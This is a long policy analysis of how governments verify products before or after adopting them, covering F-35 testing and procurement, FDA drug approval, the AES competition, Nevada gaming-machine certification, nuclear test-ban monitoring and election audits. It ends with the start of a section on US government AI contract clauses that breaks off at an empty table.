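Engineers who find a fault after production has begun have to correct both the design and every aircraft already built. The Pentagon's estimate for developing and buying the F-35 rose from $233 billion in 2001 to almost $396 billion by 2012. That year Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, called putting the aircraft into production before flight testing "acquisition malpractice". GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) names inadequate knowledge and high concurrency, the overlap of development and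 production, as the major causes of the programme's cost growth and delays.

Concurrency did give the armed forces aircraft they could use. American F-35s flew their first combat mission in 2018, five years before formal operational testing ended. But that mission was over Afghanistan, against an enemy without modern air defences, so it gave little evidence of how the aircraft would perform in the harder missions for which the Pentagon was buying a stealth fighter.

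### The law against full production without tests

Congress created the test office after a series of scandals, including malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam, according to a letter to the defence secretary from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The office and its head, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, are both known as DOT&E. In operational testing, military crews use a weapon in realistic combat conditions, which can expose problems that a check against the specification would miss.

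The main rule, section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, dates from 1989. For a major weapons programme it works as follows:

- The director must approve the test plan in writing before operational testing starts.
- The contractor's employees may not take part, except in support work that they would also do in combat.
- Computer modelling or simulation alone does not count as a test.
- The director then reports whether the testing was adequate and whether it confirmed that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.
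- The Pentagon may not make its final decision to go beyond low-rate initial production until the congressional defence committees have the report.

This is a weak pre-adoption gate. It requires a report but not a favourable one, so the Pentagon could lawfully begin full production of a weapon that the director had found ineffective. The gate also doesn't restrict low-rate production, which is supposed to supply aircraft for testing and let the factory build up speed. Under a separate section of the code, the Pentagon must explain itself to Congress if it plans to build more than a tenth of the total at this stage, but there is no upper limit. Section 4171 also allows for the Pentagon putting a weapon into use before the final decision, in which case the director must report as soon as practicable afterwards.

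Low-rate production supplied more than a quarter of the 2,470 F-35s that the Pentagon plans to buy, where a tenth would have been 247. US forces had received 812 by the end of September 2025, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*. At most 158 of those had the new computer hardware that first reached customers in July 2024, so at least 654 were of the older type. Nearly all of the older aircraft must have arrived before the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

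The military completed the F-35's initial operational tests in September 2023, and DOT&E (2024) delivered the required report the following February. Part of the testing had to wait for a simulator because the test ranges could not reproduce dense enemy air defences. DOT&E's director at the time wrote that the simulator "enabled adequate testing of the F-35".

It took about 17 years from the start of production in 2006 to verify whether the F-35 as a whole was fit for combat. The verification lag was much shorter for many individual faults, which the test office had been describing in its annual reports.

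### Aircraft accepted without their combat software

When the Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 in March 2024, newly built aircraft were going into storage. These aircraft had Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), a $1.9 billion package of new processors, memory, cockpit displays and software. A larger set of upgrades called Block 4, which includes new weapons and better radar, depends on TR-3. TR-3 was due in April 2023, but its software did not work well enough, and the government refused to take the aircraft for a year. The tests that informed the production decision had used aircraft with the older hardware, so they provided little evidence about the new ones.

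To end the halt, the programme produced a truncated version of the software, which disabled some combat functions that older F-35s had. The programme office, the armed services and Lockheed agreed that the government would start accepting aircraft with this software, and deliveries resumed in July 2024. Losey reported that month that General James Hecker, the commander of US air forces in Europe, had said, "Don't think that the TR-3 problems are over."

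By mid-September, the Pentagon had accepted 36 upgraded F-35s and was withholding $5 million per aircraft until they could fly in combat, according to *US has accepted 36 upgraded F-35s since lifting delivery pause* (Losey, 2024). If it withheld the full amount on each, the total was $180 million. Withholding the money gave the Pentagon some leverage after acceptance, when most rights to reject a product have ended. But $5 million is only about 6 per cent of the price of the Air Force's version, so Lockheed could collect most of its money for an aircraft that was not ready for combat.

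Other payments gave Lockheed little reason to hurry. GAO found that the programme had paid its contractors hundreds of millions of dollars in recent years in fees meant to encourage on-time delivery, and that a contractor could earn part of the fee even when it delivered up to 60 days late. All 110 aircraft that Lockheed delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days. Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said the October 2026 agreement aligned "financial incentives with actual performance".

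DOT&E reported that Lockheed had delivered 158 TR-3 aircraft by the end of September 2025, and that none were combat-capable when the US services received them. The test squadrons had not completed any dedicated operational testing of the new configuration. The programme had developed two software versions for field use that its own office considered unsuitable for such tests. Lockheed planned to start delivering combat-capable TR-3 aircraft in 2026, three years late.

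The older aircraft had software trouble too. The programme had planned three iterations of their latest software version and needed at least 13. In the 2025 financial year, testers filed 17 deficiency reports on it, many about functions that had worked in earlier versions. A law that requires one report before full production does not deal with such setbacks. Congress has since told the Pentagon to manage Block 4 and TR-3 as a major subprogramme. Section 4171 can also apply to subprogrammes, but it is unclear how much a limit on production could achieve when the aircraft carrying the upgrade are already in full production.

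The F-35 programme office complained that a test-office report "highlights shortcomings without adequately addressing the corrective actions" the programme had taken, as quoted in Defense Daily's *F-35 Program Says It Has ‘Eliminated’ More Than 20 ‘Readiness Degraders’*. Judging by readiness figures, those corrections do not seem to have been enough. The share of time that F-35s could perform all their assigned missions fell from 38 per cent in the 2021 financial year to 25 per cent in 2025, according to Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026). Air Force officials attributed the 2025 drop partly to software delays that left new aircraft unable to perform their missions, and also to scarce parts and corrosion.

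The Pentagon knew what was wrong with the TR-3 aircraft when it accepted them, so a verification lag does not explain the decision. It had the right to refuse them and did so for a year. But refusing them indefinitely would have left squadrons short of aircraft, and the Pentagon had no other supplier. Pilots could at least train on a jet that was not ready for combat. Accepting the aircraft may have been the better choice by 2024, but the Pentagon had limited its own options by ordering so many before the upgrade worked.

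### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and to end its contractor support. In his memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to the forces. He expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

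The office previously had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Its list of programmes to oversee also shrank, from 265 to 173, but the number of programmes per civilian post still rose from about two to nearly six.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons were now more likely to reach the forces with undocumented shortfalls. The office also lost access to test data for about two months because the order stopped contract work by the organisation that managed the data.

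Hegseth's argument has some force, because every test takes time and a weapon protects nobody until it arrives. Former senior defence officials agreed that the cuts could speed up fielding but warned of losing independent oversight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. But the F-35 is poor evidence that the test office was the main cause of delay. Testers stopped testing the older aircraft's software in February 2024 because it was unstable and had critical deficiencies, and TR-3 was late because Lockheed's hardware and software were not ready. The $300 million is also small compared with the programme's lifetime cost of more than $2 trillion.

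Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked Hegseth in August 2026 to reverse the cuts. Their letter says that by 31 July the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. Congress and the public had long used these reports to learn which weapons had failed their tests.

The law still requires test evidence before a program can proceed, but fewer people now produce it. Some purchases avoid this requirement altogether. The Pentagon has a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding, called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026, the test office was overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 projects on that route. Staff told GAO that the armed services could use it to avoid some testing requirements.

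### A right the Pentagon did not buy

Although the Pentagon could refuse an F-35, it was not free to repair the aircraft as it wished. To maintain an aircraft without its maker's help, mechanics need technical data, such as drawings, specifications and repair instructions, and programmers need source code and the right to change it. The government needs a licence to use this material and a contract that requires the contractor to deliver it, because even a broad licence is of little use without the material itself. Under the Pentagon's purchasing rules, the licence is generally broad if the government paid for the development and narrow if the contractor did.

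The F-35 programme did not secure much of what the armed services needed to maintain the aircraft themselves or hire a competitor to do so. In 2014, eight years after production began, GAO was still urging the programme office to determine which data rights the government owned, which data it needed and what they would cost. In 2023, GAO listed a lack of technical data among the problems facing military maintenance crews. Kendall, by then Secretary of the Air Force, called the original arrangement a serious mistake that had given the contractor a lasting monopoly.

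The omission concerns the cost of operating and maintaining the fleet over its life, which the programme office estimates at $1.58 trillion or more, about three-quarters of the total.

This case contradicts the claim that governments acquire control first and knowledge later, since the Pentagon lacked the control right as well. It also limits the argument that rights are cheap. A contractor that expects decades of income from repairs will charge heavily for giving up its exclusive position, even though a clause on data takes no longer to write than a clause on inspection. The evidence better fits the narrower claim that governments tend to acquire rights early when they can impose them by law or when those rights cost the supplier little, and may get the expensive ones late or never.

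A government can also acquire a right late because it doesn't yet know what it will need. To order specific data, Pentagon officials would have had to know in 2001 what mechanics would need decades later. Grossman and Hart's reasoning would support acquiring a general power in such a case, but the Pentagon left much of that power with Lockheed.

Weak rights over software can make a product harder to check. The simulator used for the F-35's operational tests needs a software model of the aircraft that matches the version under test. DOT&E warned that the programme had contracted for only one more delivery of the model after the release due in 2026, and called this unacceptable. A government with the aircraft's source code and the right to adapt it could at least try to build the later models itself. Such rights were cheapest before October 2001, while Lockheed and Boeing were still competing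 for the contract.

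## Institutional designs that put verification first

The Pentagon could buy hundreds of F-35s before it finished testing them because the law required only a report, and only before full production. Some institutions have been stricter, either keeping a product out of use until there was good evidence about it or building the means of checking before anyone had the legal right to act on the results.

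| Design | Who produces the evidence | Who pays | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval since 1962 | The manufacturer, under federal review | The manufacturer | Sale of a new drug |
| The AES encryption competition | Cryptographers worldwide, including rival designers | Mostly the cryptographers and their employers | Adoption of the standard |
| Nevada's approval of gaming machines | A private laboratory and the state regulator | The manufacturer | Use in casinos |
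| The nuclear test ban | An international monitoring network | The states that signed the treaty | Nothing so far |
| Elections that people can check on paper | Election officials, watched by the public | State and local governments | In Germany, the use of voting machines; in Colorado, certification of the result |

### Medicines: no sale without proof

Under the first federal drug law, passed in 1906, a seller needed no permission to market a medicine, and the government had to go to court to remove one with a false label. From 1912 it could also act against false claims of a cure, but only if it proved that the seller meant to defraud. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes the case of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that a former shirt salesman promoted for diabetes. The jury found for the salesman even though the government produced death certificates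 of diabetics who had taken Banbar.

In 1938, after an untested medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 107 people, Congress required manufacturers to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. But a manufacturer's application took effect automatically if the FDA did not intervene within 60 days, and the law did not generally require evidence that the drug worked.

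The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of October 1962 changed both rules. Since then a company may not sell a new drug until the FDA has approved it, and the FDA must refuse approval without "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. The law defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. In a controlled trial, researchers compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not. Doctors' testimonials are not enough. The Supreme Court explained in a 1973 opinion (FindLaw) that Congress considered doctors' impressions treacherous "no matter how fervently held".

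The law passed partly through luck. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings in 1959 because he thought drugs cost too much, but Congress dropped the price controls from his bill. The rest passed both houses unanimously after the thalidomide disaster, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve it because the evidence of its safety was inadequate.

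Thalidomide was an odd argument for requiring proof of effectiveness, since the drug's problem was safety and the 1938 rule had kept it off the American market. The real gap in the rule was that it hadn't stopped the American licensee from giving the drug to nearly 20,000 patients without approval. The FDA later linked 17 cases of birth defects in the United States to it. But a bill was ready when the scandal broke, and pharmacologists had already explained to Kefauver's committee how a controlled trial differs from the typical drug study of the time. So Congress could write a specific kind of evidence into the law.

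The amendments worked far more slowly for drugs already on sale. About 4,000 drugs that the FDA had let through since 1938 were still on the market. Their makers got two years to find evidence of effectiveness, and in 1966 the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to review that evidence. The reviewers found only 434 drugs effective for all their claimed uses. The FDA then had to withdraw the drugs that failed while manufacturers resisted, and it didn't issue detailed standards for an acceptable trial until it was already fighting one manufacturer in court. The Supreme Court helped in 1973 by letting the agency refuse a hearing to a company without the required kind of evidence.

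By 1984 the FDA had finished 98 per cent of the review and judged about a third of the drugs ineffective, according to an FDA exhibit, but it still has not finished the rest. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* records a final decision in May 2026 on tablets combining oestrogen and androgen, and lists five open proceedings, including one on amphetamines. Drugs in an open proceeding may stay on the market, and their verification lag is 64 years so far, compared with zero for a new drug.

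Manufacturers had to supply the proof for both old and new drugs, but they could keep selling an old drug for as long as the dispute lasted. A new drug earned its manufacturer nothing until the FDA decided, so the company had every reason to run a good trial quickly.

Manufacturers will also pay a great deal for approval when they cannot sell without it. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) estimate that a pivotal trial, the kind on which an approval rests, costs $30 million to $150 million. Since 1992 companies have also paid fees towards the FDA's review, and the agency used the money to increase its reviewing staff by 60 per cent. The Pentagon never found a comparable solution to its shortage of cybersecurity assessors.

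The main weakness of the design is that the company that wants to sell the drug also runs the trials. The FDA reviews the plans and results, can inspect records and can reject a poor study, but it still sees mostly evidence that the company chose to produce.

Waiting also harms patients if the drug works. For two decades after 1962, critics argued that the law had made Americans wait longer for new medicines than people in other countries, and the FDA has since relaxed the rule in several ways. Under accelerated approval, formalised in 1992, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign such as tumour shrinkage, but must confirm the benefit afterwards. This deliberately brings back a verification lag, but only for drugs with some evidence behind them.

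In February 2026 Makary, then head of the FDA, and Prasad, then head of its centre for biological products, announced that the agency would normally require one pivotal trial instead of two. By their own figures, a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing one trial by luck and about a 0.06 per cent chance of passing two. They argue that companies rarely test inert substances today, that the FDA will also want confirming evidence such as a well-understood biological mechanism, and that one good trial is better than two bad ones. Their argument is reasonable for some drugs, but judging a mechanism takes more discretion than counting trials and gives manufacturers more to argue about.

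The FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs largely follows existing practice. More than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 reached the market with a single pivotal trial, according to BioPharma Dive (2026). *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined all novel drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017, approvals were most often based on a single study. The share of studies sponsored by industry also rose. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former FDA officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

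### Encryption: letting rivals attack the design

By 1997 DES was close to the end of its useful life, and few cryptographers outside the government would have trusted a replacement that the NSA had designed in secret. NIST held a public competition to choose the successor to DES, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Entrants had to publish their algorithms and agree that, if theirs won, anyone in the world could use it without paying royalties.

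In August 1998 NIST announced 15 candidates for the Advanced Encryption Standard, from companies and universities in twelve countries (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2000, *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*). Over the next two years cryptographers tried to break them, published what they found and argued about it at two further conferences. NIST cut the field to five in August 1999. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and published the standard in November 2001.

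The competition gave skilled people a reason to look for faults, because a team could improve its own chances by breaking a rival's cipher. Eli Biham, who helped design another finalist, Serpent, had also helped discover the attack that IBM had secretly designed DES to resist. NIST did not pay the designers or the outside analysts, who worked for reputation or on their employers' time. The ciphers got far more scrutiny than NIST's own staff could have given them.

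Nobody broke any of the five finalists, but NIST could still use the attacks to compare them. Like DES, these ciphers scramble data in repeated rounds, and analysts who cannot break the full version try one with fewer rounds. By 2000 they had an attack on seven of the ten rounds of Rijndael with its shortest key, though it was far too slow to use. The other three rounds were Rijndael's safety margin. Serpent had a larger margin, but Rijndael ran faster on many kinds of computer.

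Federal agencies must encrypt sensitive data with an approved algorithm, but they did not have to use AES before this process was over, or use only AES afterwards. NIST continued to allow Triple DES, which applies DES three times, until the end of 2023. This stopgap made a wait of almost five years tolerable. It also helped that no company already dominated the market for the new standard, so nobody had much to lose from an open contest.

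A competition can only show that capable people have tried to break a cipher and failed. It also doesn't test most of what can go wrong in a finished product. In 2005 Daniel Bernstein recovered an AES key from a server by measuring how long it took to reply, without exploiting any flaw in the cipher itself. NIST had validated more than 5,700 AES implementations by 2020, according to its *AES Development*, but a product can pass these conformance tests and still leak its key through timing.

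NIST repeated the approach for post-quantum cryptography. It asked for proposals in 2016, accepted 69 into the first round and published its first three standards in August 2024. Attackers had more success this time. In early 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, a signature scheme that had reached the final round, in a weekend on a laptop. That July, weeks after NIST had kept the encryption scheme SIKE for further study, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke one version of it in about an hour on a single processor core.

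Both failures came before NIST had recommended either scheme, so the competition worked. But cryptographers had known the method behind SIKE for 11 years without finding the attack, and a government that adopted it after five years of careful review would have made a serious mistake. Partly for this reason, NIST chose standards based on more than one kind of mathematics.

NIST chose to hold open competitions for particular standards, but no rule required it to do so for others. It held one for AES but none for random number generators, and in 2006, five years after AES, it published Dual_EC_DRBG with the NSA's unexplained points in it.

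### Slot machines: checking the approved software on the casino floor

A gambler cannot tell whether a slot machine is honest by playing it. Suppose a machine should return 90 cents of every dollar staked and somebody has altered it to return 88. If the result of a one-dollar spin has a standard deviation of $6, the gambler needs about 360,000 spins before the shortfall reaches two standard deviations and can be distinguished from bad luck. At ten spins a minute, that takes 600 hours.

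Nevada therefore checks the software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the steps. A licensed manufacturer submits a new machine to a private laboratory registered with the state's Gaming Control Board. If the laboratory certifies that the machine meets Nevada's standards, the manufacturer sends the certificate and other documents to the Board, whose technical staff review them and ask questions. The machine then goes through a field trial in a casino and needs official approval before the manufacturer can sell it widely.

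State agents can later check whether the software in a casino's machines matches the approved version, usually by comparing digital fingerprints. This is much easier than it was for Huawei's equipment, because the casino regulator receives the finished program before anyone installs it and can prohibit unapproved changes.

Nevada's own laboratory used to test gaming machines. The Nevada Gaming Control Board (2012) proposed rules that let registered private laboratories inspect and certify them. Manufacturers now choose and pay the laboratory, as with American voting machines, and some of the Board's technical staff became auditors of the laboratories, according to an article republished by the laboratory company BMM. Regulators worried that a laboratory might advise a manufacturer on a design and then certify it, according to Card Player. The Board continued to run the field trials and make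 the final decision.

Casinos accept all this because it protects them too. A programmer who can rig a machine against players can also rig it against the casino, and gamblers who think the machines are crooked may go elsewhere. Nevada has its own reason to keep players' trust, since it collects a large part of its revenue from gambling. It also has a strong hold over suppliers, because a manufacturer without a licence cannot sell to Nevada's casinos.

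The best-known failure came from inside the regulator. In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer at the Gaming Control Board, altered the equipment inspectors used to check machines so that it secretly installed software during inspections. The software made a machine pay out to anyone who inserted coins in a certain sequence. Investigators caught Harris in 1995, after an accomplice tried to collect a suspicious keno prize in Atlantic City. Nevada had given very few people the knowledge to check the machines and did not supervise them closely enough.

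Nevada has also been relaxing its approval process. In 2023 it dropped the field trial for some equipment that another state had already approved under materially the same standards, as reported in GGB News' *NV Regulators Make Change to Equipment Approval Process*. A draft rule from the Nevada Gaming Control Board (2025) would allow officials to approve new machines administratively, as a 2025 state law permits. Neither change removes the laboratory test, but if many states rely on one another's approvals, one state's mistake will spread further.

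### The test ban: a working monitor without a law in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would prohibit every nuclear explosion. Diplomats had wanted such a ban since the 1950s but could not agree on how to detect underground tests. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they were easier to detect.

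In 1976, on a Swedish proposal, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientific experts to work on detecting underground nuclear tests. There was no treaty to verify and no serious negotiation in progress. The group designed a system for exchanging seismic data and tried it out with dozens of countries in 1984 and again in 1991. When test ban negotiations started in 1994, diplomats could base their arguments on the results. A third trial, which began in 1995, served as a prototype for the treaty's monitoring network.

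The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, requires its verification system to be ready on the day the treaty enters into force, so the signatories had to start building it at once. They set up a preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, and share its costs roughly in proportion to their contributions to the United Nations.

The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. Seismic stations record shock waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-pitched sound in the air. Radionuclide stations detect radioactive particles and gases, the most direct evidence that an explosion was nuclear. By June 2025, contractors and host countries had installed 301 of the stations (CTBTO, 2025). *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*, a November 2025 CTBTO statement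 on Scoop, reports 307 certified stations and laboratories.

The treaty is still not in force because nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so, including the United States, China, India and North Korea. Any one of the nine can hold it up indefinitely.

The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, from 2006 to 2017, according to CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*. The first was the hardest to detect because the explosion was small and the network was far from complete, but more than 20 seismic stations recorded it. Two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon consistent with an explosion in North Korea. After the 2009 test, no station found radioactive traces. The shock waves showed a large explosion at the test site but could not by themselves prove it was nuclear. After the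 February 2013 test, a station in Japan detected radioactive xenon about eight weeks later.

This is a good record, but North Korea announced each test, so it is weaker evidence that the network would detect a small explosion that a country tried to conceal. Below roughly 500 tonnes of TNT, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb, the network may miss a test or be unable to tell it from other events. In 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably conducting very small tests, and the public monitoring data could neither confirm this nor rule it out.

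Inspecting the site might settle such a dispute, but the right to inspect begins only when the treaty enters into force. At least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council could then vote to send a team, which could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. Until then, the CTBTO can hold practice inspections, and it planned a full-scale exercise in Namibia for 2026.

Verification has been useful even without the legal right. The signatories receive the data, so a government with its own powers, such as sanctions, can use those powers with better evidence. Each signatory can also look at the same measurements as its rivals instead of relying on American or Russian intelligence. NORSAR, the institute that runs Norway's stations, says on its *About the Treaty* page that Norway monitors in compliance with the treaty, although the treaty is not in force.

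Governments have accepted this arrangement more readily than a ban because monitoring commits them to little. A state that wants to keep the option of testing can still host a station, and the same instruments record earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and meteor strikes. The weak point is funding. The CTBTO (2026) called the long-term upkeep of the network a central focus of its work in 2025. Some of the equipment is more than two decades old, and its owners must keep funding it even though they may never get the right they are paying for.

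### Elections: checking the result instead of the machine

Drug regulators, cryptographers and gaming laboratories examine the product itself. Examining voting machines this way is slow and expensive, as the federal programme that followed the 2002 voting law showed. Election officials can avoid much of the difficulty if voters leave a record that does not depend on the machine.

*On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) defines a voting system as software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot undetectably change the outcome of an election. A scanner that counts paper ballots meets this definition because people can count the same ballots by hand, but a direct-recording electronic (DRE) machine without a paper record does not. The definition covers deliberate attacks as well as mistakes, and it does not require the code to meet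 any standard of quality.

In December 2006, Rivest recommended in *Software Independence and Encouraging Innovation in VVSG 2007* (2006) that the committee drafting the next federal voting system guidelines require software independence. By then most of the new American voting machines were already in use. The requirement did not take effect until 2021, as part of VVSG 2.0.

#### Germany's constitutional rule

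Germany reached a stricter position through its courts. It already had a form of prior verification, since the interior ministry had to approve each type of voting machine before use, as the Federal Returning Officer explains. In the 2005 federal election, 39 voting districts used electronic machines that kept no paper ballots. Two voters challenged this, and the Federal Constitutional Court agreed with them in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009). It ruled that when an election uses such machines, citizens must be able to check the essential steps "reliably and without special expert knowledge".

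The court's rule changes who must be able to verify an election. A laboratory's report satisfies an official who trusts the laboratory, but most voters cannot repeat the work. Even a perfect expert examination of the software would not be enough. The 2005 results stood because nobody had shown any errors, according to EDRi's *No e-voting in Germany* (2009), but the machines could not be used again in the September 2009 election.

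The judgment did not forbid electronic voting in principle. A machine with a paper record that voters can read might pass, but German local authorities have gone back to counting by hand. They can count cheaply because voters make only two choices on a federal ballot, whereas an American ballot can have dozens of contests. The rule was also politically easy to impose because judges needed no parliamentary majority and only a small part of the country had bought the machines.

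#### How many ballots an audit needs

American officials who want to keep their scanners can check them with a risk-limiting audit. They draw ballots at random until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, or until they have counted every ballot by hand. The course notes *Auditing Elections* define the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. If the reported winner actually lost, an audit with a 5 per cent risk limit has at least a 95 per cent chance of leading to a full hand count.

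The simplest method, ballot polling, needs only the reported totals from the machines. Suppose two candidates are standing and the winner's reported lead is *m*, as a share of all ballots. The auditors start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 1 + *m* for each sampled ballot that favours the reported winner, and by 1 − *m* for each that favours the reported loser. They stop when the score reaches 20 (1/0.05). If the race was really a tie or the reported loser won, the score has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever getting that high.

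If the reported margin *m* is right, the natural logarithm of the score rises by about *m*²/2 per ballot on average. The audit therefore needs an average of about 2 ln(1/0.05)/*m*² ballots, which is 600 for a margin of 10 per cent and 15,000 for a margin of 2 per cent. An unlucky sample can require many more.

Auditors can do much better if the scanner keeps a separate record of how it read each ballot. In a ballot comparison audit, they pick ballots at random and compare each with its record. One wrong record can inflate the winner's lead by at most two votes, when a ballot for the loser is recorded as a vote for the winner. Let *m* be the winner's reported lead as a share of all ballots. If the outcome is wrong, at least *m*/2 of the records must be wrong, so the chance that *n* random ballots all match their records is at most (1 − *m*/2)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent after about 6/*m* ballots.

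A common version of the method adds about 4 per cent to this number so that the audit can carry on after it finds a mistake. It needs about 6.2/*m* ballots:

| Reported margin | Ballot polling | Ballot comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 62 |
| 2% | 15,000 | 311 |

The required sample size hardly depends on how many people voted, so a state with millions of voters needs about the same sample as a large city. The figures are valid only if the draw is random and the margin is a share of all ballots in the contest, including blank ones. For the comparison figures, every sampled ballot must also match its record. Verified Voting (2020), a non-profit that studies election technology, likewise assumes accurate machine counts when it compares methods. At a margin of 10 per cent, a single ballot for the loser recorded as a vote for the winner adds about 68 ballots to the 62 originally needed.

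Some older scanners cannot match their records to individual sheets of paper. Officials may then have to count whole batches by hand and compare the totals, which is much more work. Stark, who invented risk-limiting audits, developed a way to use batch totals in a ballot-by-ballot audit (Stark, 2023). He calculated that his method would have needed about 1,300 ballot cards for a 2022 contest in Georgia, where the actual audit covered more than 231,000.

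#### Colorado since 2017

Colorado's legislature ordered risk-limiting audits in 2009, but the state did not carry out its first until November 2017, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Colorado completes first risk-limiting audit ever* (2017). Even in this system, the legal duty came eight years before the check. Most Coloradans vote on paper ballots they receive by post, but counties also needed scanners that could produce a record for each ballot, and software to organise the sampling.

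The state has since audited every statewide election, including the June 2026 primary. For 2025 it set a risk limit of 3 per cent (Colorado Secretary of State, *Risk-limit Set for the 2025 Coordinated Election*, 2025). By the same formula, this limit raises the sample to about 73 ballots at a margin of 10 per cent and 364 at 2 per cent. If the sample does not provide enough evidence, officials can draw more ballots or order a full recount (The Colorado Sun, 2026). Members of the public may watch the audits, and the state posts the results online (Verified Voting).

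The Colorado Secretary of State (2025) says no audit has found a discrepancy caused by a voting system malfunction. The state is judging its own system, but observers can see the paper ballots. The record supports the reported winners of the contests that officials chose to audit. It is weaker evidence about other contests on the same ballots, and a sample of 70 can easily miss small errors that would not have changed the result.

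These audits take little work compared with examining software. A few officials can check 300 ballots in a day or so. But an audit cannot repair a bad paper trail. Fryklund, in a guide for the Carter Center, lists paper ballots and a complete chain of custody as requirements, because anyone who swaps the ballots changes the evidence the audit relies on. The paper trail can also be wrong when machines print voters' choices. When University of Michigan researchers made such machines print wrong choices in a mock election, voters reported fewer than 7 per cent of the errors to poll workers.

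### What the successes have in common

In each case, a method of checking existed before the rule that depended on it. Doctors had run controlled trials before 1962, seismologists had rehearsed their methods for years before the test-ban negotiations, and anyone can count paper. But a method alone is not enough; the Pentagon had a workable way to assess its contractors' networks and did not assess most of them.

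The rule for products that had not yet been verified mattered more. New drugs stayed off the market and untested slot machines stayed out of casinos, so their makers had to supply evidence or give up the sales. This works only if people can manage without the product while they wait. Patients had older medicines, agencies had Triple DES encryption, and German voters had paper ballots. Waiting is much harder when the old product is failing, as punch-card ballots were in 2000, or when only one company can supply the new one, as with the F-35.

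Someone also has to pay for the test, and a manufacturer will do so willingly only if the market justifies the cost. A drug company can recover $100 million from a successful medicine, but a machine shop with a few small defence contracts may never recover the cost of a security assessment.

Two other conditions seem to be rare. One is a skilled checker who gains from finding a fault. Rival designers had this motive in the AES competition, and losing election candidates and governments that distrust one another's nuclear programmes have it too. Most products have no such checker with enough access to be useful. Huawei's competitors would have gained from finding flaws in its software, but Huawei would never have shown them the source code. Drug companies do not normally pay for large trials of a rival's medicine, so the FDA has to provide the scepticism itself.

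The other rare condition is a product that stays the same after the check. A molecule or a published cipher does not change, and Nevada can forbid casinos from altering approved software. Telephone networks and fighter aircraft, however, receive new software throughout their lives. Election audits avoid this problem by checking each new result, but they need a record that the software cannot alter, and no such record exists for the security of a telephone exchange.

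Institutions can put verification first without a disaster to prompt them. Deaths and birth defects drove American drug law, but the seismologists started without a crisis, and the German court acted although nobody had found a miscounted vote. These five designs are famous because they worked at least partly, so we cannot infer from them how often a government that met the same conditions would fail.

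## Artificial intelligence: rights written into United States government contracts

Federal agencies that buy artificial intelligence protect themselves largely through contract terms. In 2026 two parts of the US government pressed for broad new ones. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from, issued a clause giving the government the right to test a model and to stop using it. The Pentagon demanded the right to use models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. Unlike the drug law, neither set of terms makes a purchase wait for evidence.

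### The General Services Administration's clause

The clause, numbered 552.239-7001, took effect on 19 October 2026. It applies when an agency buys a product that depends on a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind chatbots, and the model handles government data. It does not cover a contractor's purely internal use. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its own rules, and formal rulemaking will follow.

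Four provisions deal most directly with whether a model works as promised. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes from all four but mentions no published test or pass mark for any of them.

| Provision | What triggers it | Who can produce the evidence |
|---|---|---|
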